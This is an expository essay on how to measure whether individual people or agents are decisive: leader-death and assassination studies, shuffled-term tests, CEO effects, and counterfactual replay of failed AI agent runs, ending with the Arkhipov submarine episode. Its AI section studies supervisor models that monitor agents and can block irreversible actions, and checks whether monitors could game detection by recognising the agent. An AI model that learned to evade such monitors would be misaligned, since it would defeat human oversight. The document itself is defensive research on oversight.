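If successive leaders are unrelated, ρ is zero and θ is √(0.31 × 36 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Ten years of that would leave a country about 16% richer. If leaders tend to resemble their successors, θ must be larger to produce the same J.

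For autocrats, θ is about 2.1 percentage points. The effect was particularly clear among nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties, and undetectable among 15 whose countries had parties. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders died. These results fit veto-player theory, which suggests that individuals matter more where fewer people can stop them.

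However, the contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than it looks, because finding an effect in one group and not in the other does not show that the groups differ. With only 22 deaths, J has a standard error of about 0.3 even if leaders make no difference, so part of the gap between 1.62 and 1.00 could be due to chance.

### Assassins who missed

Excluding assassinations protected the study from one source of bias but removed 28 deaths from the sample. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses such cases by comparing what followed successful assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004 with what followed failed ones. The comparison is useful because whether an attack kills the leader may be random, even though the attack itself is not.

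Suppose countries become more democratic after 30% of successful attacks on autocrats and after 10% of failed ones. If the two groups of countries were alike before the attacks, the estimated effect of success is 20 percentage points. In the actual data, killing an autocrat led, on average, to a lasting move towards democracy. The assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. The earlier study had found no unusual change in conflict after natural deaths, though Jones and Olken warned that wars might be too rare for their sample to reveal one.

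The comparison is between assassinations and failed attacks, rather than between assassinations and years without an attack. An autocrat who survives may respond by arresting opponents, in which case some of the difference comes from the effects of the failed attacks. The manner of a leader's death can also change a country, separately from the change of leader. The result is therefore good evidence that the survival of particular people has affected political institutions, but deaths from illness give a cleaner measure of the person effect.

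### Why one leader's record says so little

None of this identifies which leaders were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950, using a method similar to the one economists use to estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. They assume that leaders matter and that their quality varies about as much as Jones and Olken estimated, then ask how much a leader's growth record should change our opinion of that leader.

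A simplified version of the calculation shows the difficulty. It uses the standard deviations from Easterly and Pennings' simulations, which are 1.5 percentage points for leaders' true effects and 5 for annual luck. In this example, a country grows four points a year faster than its usual rate during a leader's five years in office.

1. The variance of true leader effects is 1.5² = 2.25.
2. The variance of luck, averaged over five years, is 5² / 5 = 5.
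3. The share of the extra growth to credit to the leader is 2.25 / (2.25 + 5) ≈ 0.31.
4. The best estimate of the leader's contribution is 0.31 × 4 ≈ 1.2 points.
5. The remaining standard deviation is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.31) ≈ 1.2 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1.2 to 3.7.

A leader may have been slightly harmful even if the country had five years of excellent growth. Measuring the leader's effect is harder still when we don't know the country's usual growth rate, because a high average may reflect the country rather than the leader. Luck has too much influence on results over a short term. A longer term reduces this problem, but a very long one leaves few other leaders to compare with.

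In the full calculation, Easterly and Pennings had to shrink average growth rates by a factor of about six. They could distinguish a leader's contribution from zero for only about 45 of the 650 leaders who served at least three years. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive contribution, and Raoul Cédras, a Haitian general, had the most significant negative one. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45. Their true effects seem to vary more than those of democratic leaders, but growth in their countries is also more erratic, which hides the difference.

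Easterly and Pennings conclude that a leader's average growth rate in office is almost useless as a measure of the leader's contribution. In their simulations it did worse than assuming that no leader had any effect. This follows from the same numbers, since a five-year average is typically off by at least √5 ≈ 2.2 points, while a score of zero for every leader is typically off by only 1.5.

The individual estimates aren't causal in the way that the death studies are, because nothing random determined when most of these leaders took or left office. Simulations by Easterly and Pennings suggested that the tendency to remove leaders in bad years would not spoil the results. The larger problem is a lack of information, which no statistical method can supply. A leader's growth record is almost certainly too little evidence to prove that the leader is indispensable.

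It may still be possible to learn about leaders as a group, because a count can reveal an excess over chance even when nobody can tell which leaders account for it. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and counted the autocrats under whom growth was unusually high or low. They found about as many growth-promoting autocrats as chance would predict, but significantly more growth-reducing ones.

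Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after these autocrats took power. Growth did not change under the apparently successful ones, so they seem to have inherited a boom. Growth was significantly lower under the unsuccessful ones. This is some evidence that they harmed growth, but autocrats do not take power at random moments. If one seizes power during a civil war, for example, the war may be responsible for some of the decline.

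### Shuffling the terms of office

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, raise two objections to the study of deaths in office. The study has very few cases (57), and an unexpected death may disrupt a government whoever takes over. A test that looks for unusual changes around deaths would count that disruption as an effect of leadership. They cite a finding by Besley and colleagues that annual growth was 0.2 percentage points lower on average in the five years after an unexpected change of leader.

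Jones and Olken had anticipated the second objection and repeated their tests leaving out the first year or two after the death. The evidence became weaker for leaders as a whole, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.17, but hardly changed for autocrats. Disruption is therefore unlikely to account for the effect among autocrats, which was already the clearest result.

Berry and Fowler's own method uses every leader, not just those who died. It relies on a statistic called r², the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of averages accounts for. The steps are:

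1. Calculate the average outcome under each leader, and the r² for those averages.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country. Each keeps the same length of service, and the outcomes stay in their original years.
3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled leaders.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher r² than the real order.

Suppose a country grows by 4%, 5% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. The averages under A and B are 4.5% and 1%, and r² is 0.94. If B had come first, the averages would be 4% for B and 3% for A, and r² would be only 0.08. The real order fits much better, as it should if A was the better leader. But there are only two possible orders, so the real one would fit better half the time by luck. With hundreds of leaders, luck is a much less likely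 explanation.

The shuffling is needed because r² can be high even when leaders have no effect. Berry and Fowler found that mayors' averages accounted for 61% of the variation in employment in large American cities. When they shuffled the mayors into years in which they mostly had not governed, the averages still accounted for 61%. Employment changes slowly and differs between cities, so almost any division of the years into blocks will seem to explain much of the variation.

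| Leaders | Outcome (change from the previous year, except for coaches) | r², real order | Average r², shuffled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | GDP | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| Countries that were always autocracies | GDP | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 |
| Countries that changed system | GDP | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.006 |
| Countries that were always democracies | GDP | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
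| US governors | State revenue | 0.432 | 0.152 | below 0.001 |
| US governors | Property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| US governors | Income per person | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| US mayors | Employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.429 |
| US mayors | Violent crime | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.690 |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Games won | 0.415 | 0.315 | below 0.001 |

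The results for national leaders broadly agree with Jones and Olken's, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Governors appear to affect outcomes they control fairly directly, such as taxes, but not the size of the state's economy. These results hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average effect of party, so differences between Republicans and Democrats do not explain them. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome in the study, even in cities that give them more independent authority.

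The method cannot detect leader effects when leaders serve equal terms. If A and B had each governed for two years, swapping them would produce the same two blocks of years and the same r². Democracies often have fixed terms, which may partly explain why the test finds so little effect there.

Berry and Fowler also estimate the size of the effects, but two of their figures are hard to reconcile. They attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to national leaders, and calculate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The standard deviation of growth in their data is 6 points, so if leaders accounted for 24% of the variance, such a leader would add √0.24 × 6 ≈ 2.9 points. An effect of 1.5 points would account for only about 6% of the variance.

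Their description of the simulations suggests a reason. They count a leader effect one-ninth as large as the random noise as a tenth of the variation, but variance depends on the squares, so the leader effect's share would be 1/82. The 1.5-point figure, which matches Jones and Olken's, therefore seems more believable than the percentage. The p-values come from the shuffling, so this problem doesn't affect them.

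Berry and Fowler found that coaches had significant effects on games won in all six sports competitions they studied. Sport is also where owners are quickest to dismiss people for bad results. In the NFL, a coach has an average 24% chance of being replaced, and a season one standard deviation better than usual lowers that by 13 percentage points. To see whether such dismissals could make coaches appear to have an effect when they have none, Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good but owners dismissed them as real owners do. Their test wrongly detected an effect between 3% and 9% of the time, close to the intended 5%, so the dismissals cannot explain results as strong as these.

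Even in sport, it takes years to tell whether a particular coach is good. The best first season by an NFL coach was in 1945, but in 62% of simulated leagues where all coaches were equally good, at least one had a first season that matched or beat it. No coach's record could be distinguished from luck before his fifth season. A national leader may be out of office by then, and can be judged on only one economy.

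The test needs only leaders' dates in office and a record of the outcome, not information about how leaders died. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, by Smith and Gray, adapts it to pre-modern history and shows in simulations that it works well on the long records historians use.

### Chief executives

Researchers have usually measured the effect of chief executives by calculating how much of the variation in companies' performance is explained by who was in charge. The estimates tend to be large. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that much of this measured effect was chance. If annual profits were random and each chief executive served for four years, the executives' average profits would still account for about a quarter of the variation, because there would be one average for every four observations. Fitza proposed generating random results for real companies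 and checking how large an effect the usual method produces.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a different statistical model still gave an effect much larger than chance. Fitza answered that chance still explained most of the effect. Berry and Fowler think his random results are a useful check but not a strict enough one, because real profits have trends and results drawn at random each year do not. A chief executive who happens to serve during a good decade will get the credit for it.

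Shuffling the chief executives deals with both problems. Berry and Fowler did this for nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards and looked at nine outcomes, including return on assets, investment and debt. Only the result for cash holdings was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. If chief executives had no effect on any of the nine outcomes and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one significant result. The test had more statistical power here than for world leaders, so it should have been able to detect fairly large effects.

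In a 2020 study, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records to examine how companies performed while their chief executives were in hospital. Profitability and investment fell, and the hospital stays of other senior managers had no similar effect. Because the same person was in charge before and after, differences between good and bad chief executives can't explain the result.

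These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Berry and Fowler tested whether some chief executives do better than others, while the hospital study tested whether having the usual one at work is better than having her absent. If boards are good at hiring, all their candidates may be about equally able, and replacing one with another will change little. Losing any of them for a month could still do damage. (The companies also differ, and a small Danish firm may depend more on one person than an American corporation with several layers of management.)

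### When the person hardly matters but the seat does

All these designs except the hospital study compare leaders with one another, so they estimate the person effect and can miss a large seat effect. Jones and Olken's formula shows how. Suppose one standard deviation of leader quality is worth five percentage points of growth a year, an enormous amount, but every leader picks a successor who is almost a copy, so that ρ is 0.99. Then

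J = 1 + 5 × 5² × 0.01 / 6² ≈ 1.03.

No study of 57 deaths could distinguish this value from 1. Anyone who took such a null result as proof that leaders don't matter would badly misjudge what could happen if a different sort of person took office or if somebody blackmailed the present leader.

The absence of a detectable effect in democracies therefore has at least two possible explanations. Courts, parliaments and parties may limit what a leader can do, in which case the seat effect is also small. Alternatively, elections may keep choosing people who would make similar decisions, in which case the seat may be as powerful as an autocrat's. Berry and Fowler cannot distinguish between these explanations from their results, and they note that finding no effect would not mean that a random person could safely replace a sitting leader. To tell which explanation applies, an analyst would have to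 examine the leader's actual powers, using the methods for tracing formal and real authority.

Averaging over years also hides single decisions. If one decision by a leader costs the country 3% of a year's output, average growth over five years falls by roughly 0.6 percentage points. Luck typically moves the difference between two such averages by 3.8 points, so the decision's effect would be too small to detect. A choice that could have caused a disaster but did not, such as a president's decision against a nuclear launch, does not appear in the growth figures.

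A leader can have a large effect overall without having high leverage at any particular moment. An autocrat who raises annual growth by two percentage points may do so through hundreds of appointments and small reforms, none of which matters much alone. Measuring the leverage of one decision would require returning to the same moment and making the other choice, which nobody can do with a country.

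## Finding the decisive step in a recorded run of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching a database, issuing a refund or sending instructions to another agent. Many systems divide the work, so that one agent plans, another looks things up and another checks the result. If the system records every step and the run fails, an engineer can restore the state before any step, replace the agent's action and let the agents continue. This method is called counterfactual replay. Repeating it many times for each of two actions gives a success rate for each, and the difference between the rates shows how much the outcome depended on that choice.

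Recorded runs are the best available test bed for claims about decisive agents, because an engineer can rerun a failed task fifty times and the recording can be complete, which cabinet minutes never are. If a method fails to find the decisive agent under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it to find the decisive person in a government.

### Three definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much of the later work uses. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. If the run then succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the run after somebody corrects agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*. The decisive step is the smallest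 *t* for which

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

The agent that acted at that step is the one responsible for the failure.

Other researchers define the decisive step differently, and the choice of definition can change which agent gets the blame. Suppose four agents handle a customer's claim for a late delivery, and the company owes £30:

- Step 2: the researcher opens last year's policy instead of the current one.
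- Step 5: the calculator applies the old rate and arrives at £20.
- Step 7: the checker, whose job is to compare the figure with the current policy, approves it.
- Step 8: the payments agent sends £20, and the system allows only one payment per claim.

The decisive step is the researcher's under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because opening the right policy would have led to the right payment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and treat a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. Their definition makes the checker's step decisive. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the correct result.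 In this run, that change is the payment at step 8.

People can agree on the facts and still reach these three answers. Any of the four agents could have saved the run by consulting the current policy, so measured decision leverage would be high at all four steps. A definition of the decisive step is largely a rule for choosing among several high-leverage steps.

Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that, after the correction, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any run decisive, however trivial, because the run will succeed if every later step is right. Replay avoids this problem by letting the agents continue as they normally would, mistakes included. This is also what an intervention means in the formula for leverage.

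No single correction may be enough. If the company owes the customer both a refund and an apology, and the agents get both wrong, correcting either one still leaves a failed run. The failure is overdetermined and neither mistake is pivotal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, deal with such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That gives an answer, but it can conceal the fact that two agents need fixing. (Dividing the responsibility between them is a job for something like the Shapley shares used for the two cars.)

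### What readers of the log can tell

Most research has relied on people to read the log of a failed run and label the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

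Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. They tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Wang and colleagues note that accuracy on steps averaged around 15% for logs of 10 steps. It fell to nearly zero for logs approaching 100 steps.

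These figures are dated, since the models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The benchmark has two parts, one with a hand-built system and one with systems assembled by an algorithm. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, the best published step accuracies were 28% on the hand-built part and 52% on the algorithm-assembled part. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report beating the previous best by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. Their method traces how an error spreads from one agent to the next, then has a model judge whether repairing a suspected step would have saved the run. It never reruns the system to test the repair, so the gain is in agreement with the experts' labels.

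Finding the decisive step was difficult at first partly because the logs were incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the input it was working from. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of cases. For instance, if an agent reports a wrong price, the log may not show whether it misread the page or received the wrong page from another agent.

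Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures, recorded with the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results. It covers two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system, whose modules for planning and using tools count as separate components. The best method that only read the records identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Adding the ability to rerun the system to test possible explanations raised the full-record figures only slightly, to 66.7% and 33.3%. An investigator with limited time should therefore find out what each agent was reading before trying more elaborate methods, such as rerunning the system.

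Even experts with complete records did not always agree. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement before any discussion using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Identifying the component seems to be easier than identifying the step, for people as well as for models.

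*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a failed run often has no single correct label. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step in 289 logs as failure-inducing or not, and described what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases, though this figure is not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' because each expert could mark several steps. The experts disagreed partly because they favored different strategies. For example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will object if they start by writing code, while another analyst may see nothing wrong with that step.

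In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them instead of pressing the experts to agree, so an engineer can start with the steps that every expert considers a mistake. When they asked models the same question several times, the collected answers matched the experts' views fairly well, and they conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were. That may be right, although a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass.

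The argument applies more to labels than to leverage. Two analysts can disagree indefinitely about whether the agent should have searched the web first, but whether the run would have succeeded if it had is a factual question. Replaying the run may show that several different changes would each have worked, in which case both analysts have found one of several real opportunities.

### The last-step shortcut

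Another weakness of labels is that a rule can sometimes predict them without using the log. Naagarajan and Streif collected failures by agents that act as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They then tested methods that read the run against rules that always name the first, middle or last step, using both these failures and existing benchmarks, including Who&When.

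| Test set | Failures | Best rule that reads nothing | Accuracy of that rule | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Llama 8B agent | 110 | Last step | 96% | 12% |
| Airline, Llama 8B agent | 34 | Last step | 88% | 53% |
| Airline, Llama 70B agent | 39 | Last step | 67% | 31% |
| Airline, Gemma agent | 27 | Last step | 41% | 44% |
| Airline, Qwen agent | 47 | Last step | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 58 | Last step | 12% | 17% |
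| Who&When, algorithm-built | 126 | First step | 16% | 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 120 | Middle step | 5% | 3% |

On the first three sets, always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time, far more often than any method in the table. This is because of how Naagarajan and Streif assigned the labels. They used replay to look for an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. Usually there was none because the agent had stopped too early, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Also, 14 of the 34 failed airline runs by the Llama 8B agent had only one step.

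In one of Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, a language model judged the airline runs of the two Llama agents. It agreed with 41% of the labels for the smaller agent and 5% for the larger, because it tended to look for an early root cause. After they told it to treat the point of giving up as decisive when the agent had merely stopped short, agreement rose to 85% and 31%, which shows that most of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition of the decisive step.

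The high scores of the last-step rule are therefore weak evidence about where agents go wrong. In failures where replay could verify a decisive step, that step tended to fall around the middle of the run, and the position rules did hardly better than chance. The shortcut doesn't explain the best results on Who&When either, since the 52% on the algorithm-built part is more than three times the score from always naming the first step. However, on the hand-built part, the best result in Zhang and colleagues' original tests, 8.8%, was worse than always naming the last step.

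Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from the accuracy of any method under test. The same check would be useful outside software. For example, someone who claims they can pick out decisive moments in diplomatic crises should have to be more accurate than a rule of always choosing the final meeting.

Perhaps their more important finding for decision leverage is that so few failures had a point of no return. In a larger collection of 596 failures by the Llama 8B agent, replay found such a point in only 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for the airline tasks and 2.3% for the shop tasks. It was 87.4% for a different agent, GPT-4.1, on telephone-support tasks. Whether a failure can be traced to one irreversible action depends heavily on the agent and the task, so an investigator should not assume that such an action exists.

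### Counterfactual replay step by step

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) score a diagnosis by whether it works, without using labels. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which an agent compensates customers for late deliveries, applies product recalls and records damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. A program checks the final state of the accounts, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

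The procedure works as follows:

1. A model reads the full record of a failed run. It names one step and one action to replace the agent's action at that step.
2. The program restores the retailer's systems by repeating every recorded action up to that step, and checks that each result is identical to the original.
3. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue alone. It does this five times, because the agent does not always behave in the same way.
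4. It restores the same state again, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five times. This is the placebo.
5. The score is the success rate in stage 3 minus the success rate in stage 4.

In symbols, for a replacement action a′ and an original action a at step *t*,

repair score = average of Y(t, a′) − average of Y(t, a),

where Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is an estimate of the difference between two interventions. The agent's leverage at that step can't be smaller than the true value of this difference, but it may be a good deal larger if other actions were better or worse than these two.

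The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, these successes could have been credited to a diagnosis that changed nothing. With the placebo subtracted, random restarts scored −0.6 points, which is practically zero.

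In one of their cases, an agent handled a customer's late-delivery claim in 44 steps and failed because of its email to the customer. Thirteen models proposed corrections:

| Models | Step | Replacement action | Successes | Successes with the original action | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
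| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a larger amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Intervening at either of two quite different steps could save this run, and one confident correction made things worse. Both successful repairs count as correct in the replay, whereas one of them would have counted as wrong in a benchmark with one label per run. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures effective intervention rather than root cause. Explaining why the agent went wrong in the first place requires other evidence as well.

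Five continuations give only a rough estimate for a single run. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

The +20 in the table could therefore easily be luck. Reducing that standard deviation to five points would take 100 continuations. Searching for the step with the highest leverage takes even more, because it requires trying many actions at every step. Trying ten alternatives at each step of a 66-step run, with only five continuations each, would take 3,300. Asking a model to propose one correction avoids nearly all of this work but may miss a better correction.

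Across 62 failures averaging 66 steps, Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. This ranking is not reliable, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The settings also differed between models. Canale and Soulis ran the Claude models below their maximum effort, and when they let Haiku reason more, its score rose by 15.2 points, enough for fourth place.

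For five of the failures, no model's proposal led to success in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and one action cannot correct them all. Choosing the best of the 13 proposals for each failure would have led to success in 72.3% of continuations, before subtracting the placebo's success rate. So current models can often find a decisive intervention in a failed run, but they also miss many.

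When Canale and Soulis made one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, choose the final step of every run but left it free to choose the action, its score fell 17.1 points, from 45.2 to 28.1. They contrast this with the 67–96% accuracy that they say the last-step rule reaches on existing benchmarks in general. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because that range comes from three sets in Naagarajan and Streif's own collection, and no position rule scored above 16% on Who&When. But the drop in score was measured by replay and does not depend on anyone's labels.

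Agreement about the decisive step was also a poor substitute for testing a repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models in 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for repairs. Agreement among several advisers is weaker evidence than one successful replay.

There are reasons to be careful about how far these results extend:

- The runs come from one simulated workplace, and a single agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.
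- Each run has only one agent, so the experiment tests whether a model can find the right step, not whether it can find the right agent among several.
- Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from on its own. A one-off slip may be harder to diagnose.

They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but only three of its 210 attempts met the first of these conditions. When they repeated its original actions in those three runs, without correcting anything, it succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a capable agent's failure may be due to chance, with no decisive step to find.

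### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Knowing afterwards which step was decisive is of limited use to someone who has to stop a failure in progress. Canale and Soulis also tested live supervisors, which followed 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and nobody told it how the run would end.

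Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Repair score after the event | Repair score live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23 points. The other three models showed no clear difference, so the results do not support the conclusion that models in general are worse at prevention. But GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is enough to show that explaining failures well does not guarantee success at stopping them.

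GPT-6.1 Sol was good at noticing trouble. It intervened in all 62 of the runs that were going to fail and in only three of the 25 that were going to succeed. But it had difficulty choosing when to act and what to do. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the failing runs, it also acted earlier than the step it named when it diagnosed the same run afterwards. The agent then had the right information but could still make the same mistake later. Sol also wrote much less at each decision than the two best supervisors, so part of the gap between them may reflect how much it reasoned.

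The supervisors could have cheated by recognising which agent they were watching, because 18 of the 25 successful runs came from the strongest agent and none of the failures did. If they had, they would have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' successful runs than on the strongest agent's. Canale and Soulis added runs to check this and found that the supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs, compared with 18% of the strongest agent's.

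DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, did about as well as the best live supervisor. This is encouraging for anyone guarding a long series of decisions, because the supervisor has to examine an average of 17 irreversible actions per run. It is also a reason not to choose supervisors by how well they explain past failures. Human explanations of past events have a similar weakness, because the people giving them already know the outcome.

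### When a restored run is not the same run

All this depends on the engineer returning to the same moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure how faithfully they can restore a run before drawing conclusions from it. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then compared how the original run and the restored copy continued from each state. The restored run took a different course in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time.

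The saved copies were identical to the originals in everything they recorded. But a computer usually takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the copies did not record the program's position in that sequence. The restored program started reading from a different place, so different tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 runs matched.

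Comparing the five restored copies with one another would have missed the error, because they all started from the same wrong state and therefore agreed. Checking outcomes would have missed it too, since the final grade was the same in every case. Only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem. The experiment used a fixed set of rules in place of a language model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not claim to know how much such differences from the original run affect real agents.

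Leverage can be estimated without exact repetition, as long as restored runs succeed as often as the original would have, averaged over chance. Starting both the correction and the placebo from the same restored state, as Canale and Soulis do, also makes the comparison between them fair. But if the restored state differs from the original in a way that matters, the result will be accurate for the restored state and not for the original.

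Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that old runs can be restored, but that success depends on what one checks. They repeated the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. With settings reconstructed from the records, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and final result. Resetting the random numbers before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the initial mismatches were harmless. In 25 of them, the text of a login credential's expiry date had changed, but 24 of these runs still matched on database changes and final result.

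Other differences stay hidden until somebody changes an action. In one run, two reconstructions passed every check. Liu and Lu then added the same short program to both, which logged out with one login credential and tried to use another. In one reconstruction the credentials were different, so the second still worked and the program's request added a row to the database's playlist records. In the other they were identical, so logging out cancelled both and the system refused the request. An engineer testing that action as a correction would have got opposite answers from the two reconstructions. Liu and Lu chose this case because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

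These errors have remedies, such as saving more of the system's state and comparing restored runs with the original. Some systems cannot be restored at all. A company that offers a model over the internet may change or withdraw it, and users may be unable to make it repeat an earlier answer exactly. Restoring a system also doesn't erase people's memories of the payments and emails it has already sent. An engineer can replace a real customer with a simulated one, but the estimate then depends on the simulation. The choice of simulation can make a large difference. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer, the score of a method for detecting failures from the text of the conversation fell from 0.81 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

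## Judging whether one person was, or will be, decisive

Nobody can rerun a historical event with a different person in charge, so claims that one person was decisive have to rest on documents, witnesses and judgements about what would otherwise have happened. The two people most often credited with preventing a nuclear war are the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov was on a submarine that American warships had trapped on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and Petrov was on duty during a false alarm in 1983. Both men seem to have acted well, but it is much less clear that avoiding nuclear war depended on them, especially in Petrov's case.

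### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to stop deliveries of Soviet missiles. Four Soviet diesel submarines were heading for the island, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October their destroyers surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make it surface. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and it had lost contact with Moscow. The senior officers were the captain, Valentin Savitsky, the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

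In the usual version of the story, which National Geographic (2016) gives, a captain could launch his nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers agreed, Savitsky gave the order, and Arkhipov talked him out of it. If this version is accurate, B-59 was a real case of three officers deciding under a unanimity rule. At a conference in Havana in 2002, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a non-governmental publisher of declassified documents, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". He began with the words "The sound bite here is", which the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* includes but people who repeat the remark tend to omit.

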